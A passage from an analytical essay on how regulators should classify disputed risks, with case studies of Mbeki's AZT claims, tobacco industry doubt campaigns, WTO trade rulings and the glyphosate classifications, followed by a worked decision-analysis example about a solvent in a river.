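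The South African dispute over AZT was more damaging. A trial published in 1994 showed that giving the drug around pregnancy and childbirth cut the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby by about two-thirds. On 28 October 1999, President Mbeki told the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature described AZT as a danger to health, and urged members to read it on the internet. In July 2002, the Constitutional Court ordered the government to let public hospitals use another drug, nevirapine, for the same purpose. Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, cites an estimate that the delay in introducing such drugs led to about 35,000 unnecessary infections among babies between 2000 and 2005.

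Weinel calls the AZT controversy counterfeit because Mbeki lacked expertise. Mbeki had read papers but had spent little time with specialists, who learn from one another at conferences and workshops which papers to trust. This is a strange reason, because Mbeki was citing other people's research, and a layperson can draw attention to a real dispute, just as a resident might point out that toxicologists disagree about the drinking water. A better reason is that Weinel searched intensively and found only one peer-reviewed paper that clearly concluded AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, and it appeared in November 1999, after Mbeki's speech.

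In 2011 Leah Ceccarelli, a scholar of rhetoric, defined a scientific controversy as manufactured when someone tells the public that scientists are still debating a matter on which they overwhelmingly agree. Her cases are Mbeki's challenge to AIDS science, scepticism about global warming, and intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. A board using this definition compares what the public hears with what specialists think. It doesn't have to assess the speaker's qualifications or sincerity, and Mbeki may well have believed what he said.

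### The danger of excluding people who are right

Outsiders can find it hard to discover what specialists think. In 1992, the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied members of Congress against funding LIGO, an expensive detector for gravitational waves. He argued that the much simpler bar detectors he had invented were just as sensitive. The question looked unsettled, because Weber could show Congress at least two published papers in his favour and his opponents could show a published refutation. But physicists had already rejected Weber's claims at conferences in the 1980s and hadn't bothered to do so in print, as Weinel recounts from a book by Collins. An official without that account would have needed to know which physicists to ask.

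The people whom officials exclude will also contest the label. Anthony Brink, a lawyer whose writings had prompted Mbeki's challenge, does so in *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*. He takes "inauthentic" to mean that AZT is incontestably safe for pregnant women, and disputes that. But Weinel had claimed only that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Letting scientists decide whose disagreement is scientific raises a more general worry. *There's No Such Thing as a Scientific Controversy* (2019), a review of 81 studies of rhetoric and technical communication, finds that this literature privileges the boundaries scientists draw, and recommends dropping the word "scientific".

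The most serious danger is that the board excludes someone who is right. Weinel accepts that a rejected claim may turn out to be true. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that continents drift, and many geologists dismissed or ignored the idea until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s. An official who applied the fourth criterion in 1940 might well have treated the question as settled. That mistake would have hurt nobody, but ignoring a dissenter who is right about a hazard could lead to deaths.

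Counting every dissenter isn't necessarily cautious, however. Some people argued that Britain should have acted on Wakefield's warning as a precaution. The National Health Service replied that three separate injections would leave children at risk of the diseases while they waited for full protection. In South Africa, too, acting on the dissent meant withholding a drug that worked.

Weinel allows a closed question to reopen when new findings, or new readings of old evidence, start a fresh argument among specialists. Someone has to be able to produce those findings, so a board that leaves a dissenter's view out of the classification can still recommend funding research on it, particularly if the harm would be severe.

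### Evidence that depends less on the dispute

Some evidence about experts is easier to check than their arguments, and a forecasting record is the most direct. Christensen imagines two friends who have split restaurant bills in their heads for years and checked their disagreements with a calculator, so they know they are right equally often. People can check weather forecasters in a similar way, by seeing the next day whether it rained.

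For rare disasters, the record builds up slowly. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of twenty years without an accident is 12 per cent on the higher estimate and 98 per cent on the lower one, so twenty such years would support the lower estimate by about eight to one. But if the estimates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, both experts would expect twenty years without an accident, and the record would hardly help the board choose between them. Experts can build up a record faster by forecasting smaller events, such as near misses, but the board must then assume that those who forecast near misses well also forecast disasters well.

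The frequency of comparable events doesn't depend on anyone's skill. With thousands of cases, as for car accidents, it can settle most of the factual dispute. With no cases, it gives only an upper limit. If n independent trials pass without an accident, the highest accident probability p per trial that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

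A hundred years without an accident can't rule out a yearly chance of almost 3 per cent. Experts may also disagree about which safety records are comparable. Supporters of a new type of reactor may want to count the safe years of every older type, while its critics may want to count none of them.

Models are useful if someone has checked their predictions against measurements, but only under conditions similar to those of the check. A model that predicts tumours in rats at high doses may be wrong about people at low ones. Camps can also disagree about whether a check succeeded. In 1984, Weber calculated that his bars were far more sensitive than other physicists believed. When astronomers observed a supernova in 1987, only his group and an Italian one had bars running, and they reported 12 coincidences between their bars and the supernova's emissions. Nearly everyone else in the field still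 thought Weber was wrong, even though this looked like a successful prediction.

Researchers can also ask each expert for a best estimate and a range. If ten experts all say that the chance of harm lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, they agree that nobody knows, which supports the uncertain class. If five are sure that it is about 1 in 1,000 and five are sure that it is about 1 in 10, they have a dispute. The pooled answers can look equally wide in both cases, so it helps to split the spread into two parts:

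total variance = average variance within experts + variance between their best estimates.

The part of the uncertainty within experts is large when they are all unsure, and the part between experts is large when they split into camps. The board still can't tell from this whether more research would bring the camps together.

The result also depends on whom the researchers ask. Mbeki's advisory panel on AIDS had 33 members. A leading South African scientist told Weinel that about 16 of them were dissidents, who doubted that HIV causes AIDS or that the drugs against it worked. The scientist added that these were practically all the dissidents there were. A survey of the panel would have found a roughly even split on questions where specialists overwhelmingly agreed.

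### Doubt about tobacco

The tobacco dispute shows how a claim can be arguable at first and counterfeit later. In 1950, British and American studies found that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They said that authorities disagreed about what caused lung cancer and that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes. They also promised to pay for research.

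A board applying Weinel's criteria in 1954 would probably have had to call the dispute over smoking and cancer genuine, because qualified scientists were still arguing. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, raised a good objection a few years later when he suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Nobody had assigned people to smoke at random, so the studies couldn't exclude this. Fisher was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. A board could have discounted his opinion under Independence for that reason, but it would still have had to answer his argument.

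In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what would have to be true if smoking were harmless and some trait explained the whole difference in cancer between smokers and non-smokers. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk could then be no larger than the ratio of the trait's frequency in the two groups. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among them, and nobody had found such a trait. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had been following about 40,000 British doctors since 1951, and in 1956 they reported that deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked. This was close to a forecasting test, because they had recorded the doctors' habits before the deaths occurred.

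In January 1964, an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Anyone who kept telling the public that scientists were undecided was manufacturing a controversy in Ceccarelli's sense. In a 1969 memo, which Weinel quotes at the start of his paper, an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product", and called doubt the means of "establishing a controversy".

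The memo is good evidence of motive, but a board in 1969 could hardly have counted on seeing a company's internal papers. It could have read the study of doctors and the committee's report. The years in between are the hardest to judge. In 1957, many specialists were convinced but Fisher was not, and Cornfield's answer did not appear until 1959. This looks like one of the borderline cases that Weinel admits his criteria won't decide.

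### Who gains from each class

The tobacco companies wanted people to doubt that smoking caused lung cancer, but they would not have wanted the risk placed in Renn's uncertain class, because precaution might have meant limits on sales. In 1954 they were closer to asking for the complex class, which would have let people keep smoking while experts did more research. By 1964, the evidence on the cause supported treating lung cancer from smoking as a simple risk, and routine regulation followed in 1965, when Congress required warning labels.

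In other disputes, the side that wants restrictions stresses uncertainty. Weinel describes how critics of genetically modified crops call for precaution by pointing to gaps in the evidence about whether the crops will cross with ordinary plants. He also quotes the Republican pollster Frank Luntz, who advised keeping "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" in the debate about global warming, where uncertainty served as a reason to wait. Doubt helps whichever side the default rule favors. That is the seller if regulators must prove harm before they act, and the opponents if the seller must prove safety first.

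Parties can also gain by denying that a dispute exists. A manufacturer that wants its product treated as routine benefits if the board dismisses toxicologists' concerns as manufactured, so the board should check that accusation as carefully as the concerns themselves. It can also ask everyone who argues for a class whether they would describe the evidence the same way if the consequences were reversed. People may not answer honestly, but the board can compare their answers with what they have said about other hazards. If a company demands proof of harm before its own chemical is restricted but urges precaution about a competitor's, its interests are probably shaping both positions.

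## Who assigns the class and how the assignment is challenged

A manufacturer and its critics can each gain from a particular class, so it matters who assigns it. Renn raises this question in the White Paper and admits that the parties may contest the class and never agree on one. He proposes a screening board where they argue about it before the assessment begins.

### The screening board

Renn would fill the board with members of the team that assesses the risk and the public's concerns, the managers who will act on the results, and key stakeholders such as companies, campaign groups and related government agencies. For traces of industrial chemicals in drinking water, the board could include toxicologists, survey researchers, the officials who set limits, the manufacturer, the water companies and an environmental group.

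He calls their discussion, which is part of pre-assessment, a "design discourse". The members choose how to assess the risk and the concerns, set priorities, arrange who will take part later, and lay down conditions for the remaining steps, but they don't decide whether the water is dangerous.

Mixing the membership makes sense because the assessors know the evidence, the managers know which procedures their agency can carry out, and the stakeholders are likely to notice when a class suits somebody else. But Renn gives the board no voting rule and describes no appeal. He expects new data to lead to re-sorting, which is little help to a resident who has no new data but thinks the board misjudged the existing evidence.

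If the members can't agree, Renn's fallback is a detailed worst-case analysis of monitoring and surveillance, which he thinks may be the only compromise they can reach. For the drinking water, they would ask how soon a laboratory could detect harm, how strong the surveillance is, and whether anyone could remove the source and later restore it. This fallback gives a manufacturer a reason to keep disagreeing if it expects its colleagues to choose "uncertain" and could accept monitoring. Renn knows that some participants may benefit when an inclusive process collapses, and he recommends agreeing on rules against destructive tactics.

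### Whom to seat

Renn includes more participants with each successive class. For a simple risk, agency staff talk to the people directly exposed and to those who provide the product. Experts join the discussion when the risk is complex, and policymakers and the main stakeholder groups join when it is uncertain. For an ambiguous risk, even people affected only indirectly are included.

The right participants depend on the class, but the board has to meet before anyone has assigned one. This is the same circularity argument, applied to people instead of evidence.

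Renn's proposed board looks most like the group he recommends for uncertain risks and is therefore likely to miss ambiguity. He defines stakeholders as socially organised groups, so a shopper who dislikes the idea of genetically modified food but belongs to no organisation has no seat on the board. Surveys could bring that shopper's views to the board, but they are part of the assessment that the board has yet to plan.

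This circular problem is easier to solve than the first. A board can notice that somebody is missing without including a representative of everyone with a legitimate interest. An agency could keep one standing board for all hazards and let any group ask for a hearing. The agency would also need to commission a quick survey when the board suspects that unorganised people object.

Somebody still has to appoint the board. Giving the job to another board raises the same question, so the power to appoint must ultimately rest with a minister, a parliament or an agency that already has legal authority. This works well for stakeholders' seats, because choosing whose interests to represent is a political job, but less well for experts' seats, as President Mbeki's AIDS panel showed.

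Elected politicians also have to justify delegating power to unelected people. König (2010), in *Compatibility of the SAFE FOODS Risk Analysis Framework*, calls such delegation one of the major challenges to democratic governance. She examines a European research project's proposal to add a formal framing stage before food risks are assessed. The organisers of this stage would record where experts, managers and interested parties agree and disagree, and use that record to decide which questions the assessors should answer. König concludes that the proposal is compatible with EU law if its designers respect the legal roles of the agencies, the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. She also points to a tension with the legal separation of assessors from managers. A screening board would face this tension more directly because it includes both.

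Unlike the members of Renn's board, participants in the framing stage don't have to agree on a class. They leave a written record of their disagreements. Someone else must still turn that record into a procedure, but outsiders such as a court or a newspaper can later compare the record with the decision and see which disagreements that person ignored.

### Critics of the scheme

Renn reports that Marjolein van Asselt, a Dutch risk researcher, criticized the scheme in 2005 for linking complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity too rigidly to particular forms of discussion. With nuclear energy, for example, engineers can study how often a cooling pump fails while citizens argue about what they owe to people who will live near the waste. Assigning nuclear energy a single class would push both questions into the same procedure.

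Renn replies that the scheme describes ideal cases and offers guidance, not a strict recipe. This answers the charge of rigidity but makes the board less useful, because if the class is only a suggestion, the manufacturer and its critics can reopen the choice of procedure at every later step.

Van Asselt developed her criticism with Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, in *Global Risk Governance*, which Renn and Walker edited in 2008. Löfstedt and van Asselt called for further simplification, clearer positioning and some rethinking of the framework. They wanted a model that practitioners could easily understand and that still reflected the state of research. Simplicity matters on a mixed board, where a water company's lawyer, for example, would have to learn that "ambiguous" doesn't mean "unclear" in the framework. In a foreword to the same book, however, Peter Sutherland, who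 managed risk at an Australian insurer, called the four categories an important contribution and wondered why nobody had thought of them before.

In *The practice of risk governance*, Boholm, Corvellec and Karlsson (2012) make the more basic objection that formal models describe the work badly. They studied public transport management, river management and railway planning. In all three, people handled risks through routines, trust, mutual understanding and a shared commitment to the infrastructure, while working around rules from several levels of authority. On this account, history, place and institutions shape how an organisation governs a risk. A planner may never be asked for a class, because the choice of department has already determined how colleagues will treat the problem.

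This is a good reason to doubt that a board could simply take over from existing organisations, but it is a weaker argument against having a board for a new and contested technology. Railway planners can rely on trust and shared purpose because they have had time to build them, but the parties to a bitter dispute usually lack both.

### Questions in a fixed order

A board could find it easier to answer set questions than to debate the class as a whole. In *The precautionary principle*, Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004) describe such a scheme, which they and their colleagues developed for the European Commission between 2001 and 2003. Screeners answer four questions in order, and the first "yes" determines the main form of appraisal.

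| Question | Appraisal if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is the threat definitely serious? | Presumption of prevention: a ban or restriction unless there is an overriding justification |
| Is it scientifically uncertain? | Precautionary appraisal, with the burden of persuasion on those who propose the activity |
| Is it complex or large in scale? | Extended risk assessment by independent specialists |
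| Is it socially and politically ambiguous? | Discussion with stakeholders and affected citizens |
| None of these | Standard risk assessment by agency staff |

The order in which screeners consider the classes matters most when people disagree about whether a risk is complex or uncertain, because whoever sets that order in effect chooses the default. Renn and colleagues put uncertainty first. Their screeners ask whether the theory is sound, whether the product is substantially new, and whether the available models and data are sufficient and applicable. Doubt on any one of these points rules out ordinary risk assessment. A new mixture of chemicals would probably go to precautionary appraisal, even if some toxicologists thought that a few more studies would explain how it acts. A board that moved to precaution only if expert work failed would start with those studies instead.

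The first two questions also make doubt less useful to manufacturers than it was to the tobacco companies. A manufacturer can escape the presumption of prevention by showing that the threat is not definitely serious. But if it does so by pointing to gaps in the science, the threat moves to precautionary appraisal, where the manufacturer has to do the persuading.

The screeners judge ambiguity by looking for political mobilisation, conflict between institutions, unevenly distributed harms and benefits, and signs that news coverage is amplifying the issue. They can check most of this without knowing any toxicology. But a campaign group can produce mobilisation and headlines whether or not specialists share its worries.

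The scheme also treats mixed cases differently from Renn's other work. In *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, high ambiguity leads to public deliberation however uncertain the risk is. Under this scheme, screeners ask about uncertainty first, so a risk that is both uncertain and ambiguous goes to precaution. The difference is smaller in practice because Renn and colleagues allow screeners to send different aspects of a threat to different appraisals in parallel. They also concede that the questions overlap too much for a clean step-by-step procedure.

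Stakeholders can join the screening because it rests on value judgements, such as what to protect, which harms to count and what level of statistical significance to require. Renn and colleagues warn that extra participants take time, make decisions harder for outsiders to follow, and often lead to inconsistent compromises. They therefore add participants only when this should improve the decision or seems fair on democratic grounds.

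The project tested its approach on organic chemicals. Researchers calibrated a series of filters with data on historical chemicals, and the filters then completely separated economically important high-volume chemicals from those named in the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm environmental agreements. This shows that simple criteria can reproduce decisions that took governments decades. It is weaker evidence about contested risks, because the researchers set the filters already knowing which historical chemicals had turned out badly.

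### The missing example

No agency appears to have set up the kind of screening board Renn described and let it assign the four classes. The closest example is at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which receives hundreds of requests for risk assessments each year. *Societal insights in risk communication planning* (2023) describes how EFSA staff screen incoming requests and consider likely public concerns, following the first two stages of the IRGC framework. The screening helps them plan communication but doesn't determine how the scientists assess a pesticide or who has a say in the decision.

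In the case studies that Renn and Walker collected, researchers generally applied the framework themselves. Caroline Kuenzi and Jeff McNeely, for example, sorted the risks of nature-based tourism into the four classes in a section of their chapter. Such exercises can show that the categories are usable, but they don't involve a manufacturer who stands to lose from the result.

IRGC's experience suggests how hard it could be to agree on a class. In 2010 it prepared a report on solar radiation management, cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight. Morgan and colleagues recall that the council's board, which included people from government and industry, was not comfortable issuing the report as an official product because the subject was so controversial. IRGC published it under the authors' names instead and later did the same with a few other topics. If a board hesitates even to endorse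 a report that calls for research, a manufacturer and its critics may well fail to agree on a class that determines who can sell which products.

Another IRGC project avoided the need for agreement. At a workshop in 2013, reactor vendors, utilities, regulators and researchers used detailed workbooks to record their views on six small nuclear reactor designs, covering technical issues and the danger of the designs helping to spread nuclear weapons. The organisers could then publish a range of expert judgements. A screening board could begin in the same way, with each member writing down a class and the reasons for it before the bargaining starts.

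### Controversy and insufficient evidence in trade law

Some laws make governments choose between categories much like "complex" and "uncertain", and let opponents challenge the choice. One is the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)*, which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Article 5.1 requires governments to base these rules on a risk assessment. Article 2.2 forbids them to maintain a rule without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 allows.

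Article 5.7 applies when the relevant evidence is insufficient. A government may then act provisionally on the information it has, but it must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Article 5.7 is therefore the closest thing in trade law to the uncertain class. Article 5.1 covers risks that experts can assess, including complex ones.

When governments disagree about which article applies, a WTO panel decides. The losing side could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body until December 2019, when it became unable to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

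The Appellate Body defined insufficient evidence in a 2003 case about Japan's restrictions on American apples, which Japan feared would spread fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. It ruled that Article 5.7 applies only when evidence is insufficient, and that scientific uncertainty alone doesn't trigger it. Evidence is insufficient if it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment, either quantitative or qualitative. Scientists had studied fire blight for a long time, so Japan could not rely on the remaining doubts.

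In EC–Biotech, which a panel decided in 2006, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops. Part of the case concerned nine bans or restrictions in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on maize and oilseed rape that the EU had already approved. The EU defended them as provisional measures under Article 5.7. The panel rejected this defence because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed each product, so the evidence was evidently sufficient for an assessment. It also found that the national measures were not based on the kind of risk assessment Article 5.1 requires.

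The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also did not accept that evidence becomes insufficient merely because a government wants a higher level of protection. A government could respond to uncertainties within a valid risk assessment by choosing a stricter measure than another country would, but it could not claim that nobody had been able to assess the crops.

The panel's reasoning has a gap. A committee that completes an assessment has judged the evidence sufficient, but critics of the crops disputed that judgment. If any completed assessment settled whether the evidence was sufficient, whoever assessed a product first could keep it out of the uncertain class.

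The Appellate Body addressed this problem in 2008, in two rulings known as Continued Suspension, which concerned hormones that farmers give cattle to promote growth. In 1998, it had ruled that Europe's ban on meat from such cattle lacked an adequate risk assessment, although it accepted that governments may sometimes rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. The EU commissioned new research and adopted a new law in 2003. The law banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently on the basis of a risk assessment, and banned five others provisionally because the EU considered the evidence insufficient. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory duties on European goods, and the EU brought a case against them.

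The panel noted that international experts had already assessed the five hormones. It said that earlier evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called the basic knowledge into question. The Appellate Body found this too demanding and said that new evidence from a qualified and respected source only had to cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still supported the earlier conclusions. An international standard didn't prevent a government from arguing that the existing evidence had become insufficient, particularly if the government sought a higher level of protection and needed to ask different questions.

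The Appellate Body also distinguished scientific controversy from insufficient evidence. Assessors may be able to complete a proper risk assessment even when scientists disagree, so controversy alone doesn't justify provisional measures under Article 5.7. The article applies when gaps in the evidence prevent a sufficiently objective conclusion about the risk.

This distinction makes it easier for a board to choose between "complex" and "uncertain". The board can ask whether assessors could do an adequate assessment now, even with a wide range of estimates, rather than whether future research will end the dispute. The two camps in the drinking-water case might still answer differently, because "adequate" leaves room for judgement, but they would at least be discussing existing studies.

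Trade law attaches different consequences to the classes than Renn does. Under his framework, calling the chemicals complex lets the manufacturer carry on while experts work. Under the SPS Agreement, governments can restrict a product by either route, but only Article 5.1 supports a lasting measure. A government that wants a permanent ban therefore has a reason to argue that the evidence is sufficient, as the EU did for oestradiol-17β. Governments also don't consistently prefer caution. An IRGC comparison summarised by Morgan and colleagues found that European rules were stricter on hormones in beef, while American rules were stricter on mad cow disease and unpasteurised dairy products.

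The Appellate Body also limited the role of panels. The government assigns the class, and a panel should check whether the government's risk assessment has coherent reasoning and respectable science behind it. The panel should not carry out its own assessment or decide which scientists are right.

Panels need expert advice even for this, so they must decide which experts to trust. In the hormones case, the panel consulted two scientists who had taken part in the international assessments that the EU was criticising. The Appellate Body ruled that this was unfair to the EU. The ruling was a legal version of the demand for independent grounds, but it can exclude people who have already assessed a hormone, and they usually know the evidence best.

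The Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings but could not complete the analysis itself. More than a decade after the first complaint, it left open whether the evidence on the five hormones was insufficient. The EU and the United States settled their dispute in 2009 with a deal on trade in beef from untreated cattle.

### Two labels for glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup. In March 2015, a panel of 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

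A common explanation is that IARC judges hazards while EFSA judges risks. IARC's categories do rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many people it will harm. Later in 2015, IARC placed processed meat in the same top category as tobacco, although smoking kills far more people. EFSA must also estimate exposure and compare it with doses it considers safe, because governments use its work to decide whether farmers may spray a pesticide and how much residue may remain in food.

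That explains why the two bodies can give different advice about a bowl of cereal, but not why they disagreed in 2015, when EFSA's conclusion was also about the hazard. If glyphosate can't cause cancer, the amount in the cereal doesn't affect cancer risk.

Some of the difference came from what they assessed. EFSA evaluated glyphosata itself, the active substance that the EU was considering for renewed approval. IARC also considered studies of the products that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. The evidence differed as well. IARC used publicly available studies, while EFSA also had unpublished ones because EU law required manufacturers to supply data for approval.

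IARC and EFSA also disagreed about what the shared evidence showed. IARC found limited evidence from studies of people, mostly farm workers, that glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. EFSA called that evidence very limited. IARC considered the evidence from animals sufficient and gave weight to tumours that became more common as the dose rose. The European assessors relied more on comparing each dose group with untreated animals, and on how often the same tumours occurred in untreated animals in other experiments. The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain these differences in judgment, which are like those that divided the pathologists who read the dioxin slides.

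Neither label is a governance class. "Probably carcinogenic" describes the evidence for one effect, and it doesn't settle whether an agency should consult citizens or commission more studies. A board could still use both labels as evidence, since two competent bodies had examined much of the same material and disagreed about the hazard. That was reason enough to keep the cancer risk out of the simple class in 2015. The case for "complex" was fairly strong, because both bodies could name the studies and statistical choices behind their disagreement. People who objected to industrial farming or to Monsanto raised other questions, which belong in the ambiguous class.

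Other people then gave the labels legal force. California requires warnings about substances known to the state to cause cancer, and its law refers to IARC's findings. State officials listed glyphosate in 2017, but federal courts stopped them from requiring the warning, partly because most regulators did not share IARC's view. American juries heard the same dispute in lawsuits over Roundup. In 2018, the first jury to decide such a case awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which courts later reduced to about $20 million. IARC's classification helped to bring about both California's attempt to require a warning and the lawsuits.

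In Europe, campaigners challenged how EFSA had reached its conclusion. The EU's General Court ruled in 2019 that EFSA had to disclose unpublished studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer, because the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Since 2021, EU law has required EFSA to publish most of the studies that companies submit, so critics can now check evidence that they could not see in 2015.

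Scientific evidence has not resolved the disagreement over how to classify glyphosate. EFSA reported in 2023 that it had found no critical areas of concern, although it listed gaps in the data. EU countries then did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the European Commission made the decision and approved glyphosate until 15 December 2033. In 2026, European farmers can therefore still use a substance that IARC classifies as probably carcinogenic, while Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, still faces American lawsuits.

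### Comparing the classifiers

Producers are a fourth candidate for assigning a governance class, besides a mixed board, an expert agency and a court. Under the EU's rules on chemical hazards, companies must classify a substance themselves if it has no official classification. They sometimes label the same substance differently, and they must then make every effort to agree. AI developers also judge the risks of their own models.

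| Classifier | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening board | Broad, but uneven on technical questions | Members have interests, which others can see and oppose | Untested; deadlock is likely in bitter disputes | Unclear unless the law adds published reasons and an appeal |
| Expert agency | Deep, but dependent on available data | Good if it controls conflicts of interest | Months to years | Answers to governments, and often to courts |
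| Court | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Strong | Often years, and only after someone sues | Public reasons, and usually an appeal |
| Risk producer | Best on its own product, narrower on wider effects | Weak | Fast | Weak unless outsiders can inspect the evidence |

A producer often knows about a hazard before anyone else, so a system that ignores its knowledge will be slow. But producers may hide what they know, as tobacco companies did. Renn discusses a way to use companies' expertise without relying on trust, in which government sets standards, companies plan how to meet them, and outside inspectors and insurers check the results. Similarly, a producer could propose a class and submit its evidence, and an inspector would look for tests it had left out. This requires an inspector who doesn't depend on the company for future contracts.

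An expert agency is the most plausible body to assign the class first. It can compare a company's studies with published research and act without waiting for a lawsuit. Its main weakness is that specialists may overlook objections outside their speciality. EFSA's toxicologists can study tumours in mice, but they have no special authority on whether Europe should farm with less weedkiller.

A mixed board could correct this weakness if it advised the agency instead of replacing it. Its members could say which questions the agency had missed and whether the agency had mistaken a conflict of values for a shortage of data. The agency would have to answer their objections in writing, but the members would not need to agree with each other, so a deadlock could no longer stop the process. Giving the board the final decision makes more sense when the dispute is mainly about values, because the agency's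 technical knowledge matters less.

Courts are poorly placed to assign a class, as the hormones case showed, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence, explained its choice and kept people with a stake in the result off its panel of experts. A court can order the agency to reconsider without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. But court review protects people unevenly, because Monsanto could afford years of litigation while people who drink from a contaminated well may not be able to pay for a single hearing. They would need a cheaper way to challenge a class, such as a right to demand a written review from the agency when they can point to evidence or objections it overlooked.

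## How to act while the class is still disputed

A written review takes months, and the dispute over glyphosate has lasted more than a decade. Meanwhile, farmers have to decide whether to spray their fields. An agency that leaves the class open is still making a choice, because people carry on with what they were doing. Some laws settle in advance how to treat doubtful cases. Where they don't, the agency has to pick a procedure before the experts agree, and it can start by working out what would be lost under each procedure if it proved to be the wrong one.

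### A solvent in the river

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A factory wants to use a new solvent, and traces of it would reach the river that supplies a town with drinking water. The agency has three options:

- Routine treatment lets the factory discharge the solvent up to a standard limit.
- Precaution makes the factory keep the solvent in sealed equipment, which may occasionally leak, until toxicologists know more.
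- Reversible use with monitoring lets the factory discharge small amounts while a laboratory tests the water and the townspeople's health. The permit lapses if harm appears.

A sceptic puts the chance that the solvent is harmful at 0.001, and a pessimist puts it at 0.2. They agree on the losses, which are measured in millions of dollars and include illness, cleanup and lost production.

| Procedure | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | Expected loss for the sceptic | Expected loss for the pessimist |
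|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Precaution | 100 | 20 | 20.08 | 36 |
| Reversible use with monitoring | 300 | 5 | 5.295 | 64 |

The expected loss weights each outcome by its probability. For precaution, the sceptic adds 0.001 × 100 to 0.999 × 20 and gets 20.08. If p is the probability of harm, routine treatment and precaution have the same expected loss when

1,000p = 100p + 20(1 − p), so p = 20/920, or about 0.022.

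This sets a standard of proof, as the earlier calculation about inductive risk did. The agency should be about 98 per cent sure that the solvent is harmless before it chooses routine treatment over precaution.

The sceptic's estimate of p is well below the break-even point, and the pessimist's is well above it. The agency can't calculate expected loss without a value for p, so using the formula brings back the first-order dispute. Averaging the two estimates doesn't help much, because the choice of average changes the decision. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, which favours precaution. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1.4 per cent, which favours monitoring.

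The calculation shows which disagreements affect the choice. With all three options available, routine treatment has the lowest expected loss if the chance of harm, p, is below about 0.7 per cent, monitoring if it is between 0.7 and 7 per cent, and precaution if it is higher. The agency doesn't need to wait for toxicologists to agree whether the chance of harm is 10 or 40 per cent, because it should choose precaution either way.

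Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes "bottom-up" methods, in which analysts take a policy, find the conditions under which it would fail, and only then ask scientists how likely those conditions are. In a simplified study of Boston's water supply, analysts calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the reservoirs' reliability below 95 per cent. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be too dry, which is easier than predicting the weather.

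### Everyone's second choice

Monitoring is the second-best option for both camps. By their own estimates, it costs the sceptic 4.3 million dollars more than routine treatment and the pessimist 28 million more than precaution. If the other camp gets its way, those extra costs rise to 19.1 million for the sceptic and 164 million for the pessimist. The sceptic should therefore accept monitoring unless they are more than about 77 per cent sure of winning the argument over the class, and the pessimist should accept it unless they are more than about 83 per cent sure.

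This helps to explain why Renn thought that a divided screening board might be able to agree only on monitoring and reversible steps. But an option that both camps can accept isn't necessarily the cheapest. The extra costs total 32.3 million for monitoring and only 19.1 million for precaution, though the sceptic bears the whole cost of precaution. The fallback also isn't neutral between the classes, because Renn recommends monitoring and reversibility for uncertain risks. A manufacturer that accepts them has therefore accepted a mild version of the procedure it was arguing against.

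The table also leaves out what the agency would learn. Suppose both camps agree that a harmful solvent would produce a warning sign in half of all years, and a harmless one in 1 per cent of years. After two years without a warning, the pessimist's estimate falls from 20 to about 6 per cent, and monitoring becomes their first choice. After six such years, it is about 0.4 per cent, and they should accept routine treatment. One warning raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to about 5 per cent, and a second raises it to about 70 per cent, which is enough to justify precaution.

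People who disagree about a hazard may still agree on what would change their minds, and they should write it down before monitoring starts. In a planning exercise for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport that Helgeson describes, an increase of more than 10 per cent in aircraft emissions would trigger higher landing fees for the most polluting planes. With the threshold set in advance, nobody would have to decide during a dispute whether the increase was serious.

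The camps do need to agree on which signs to watch for, though. If the pessimist fears a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, six years without any cases are no evidence that the solvent is safe.

### Minimax regret

Around 1950, the statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret, a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss from the best available option in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

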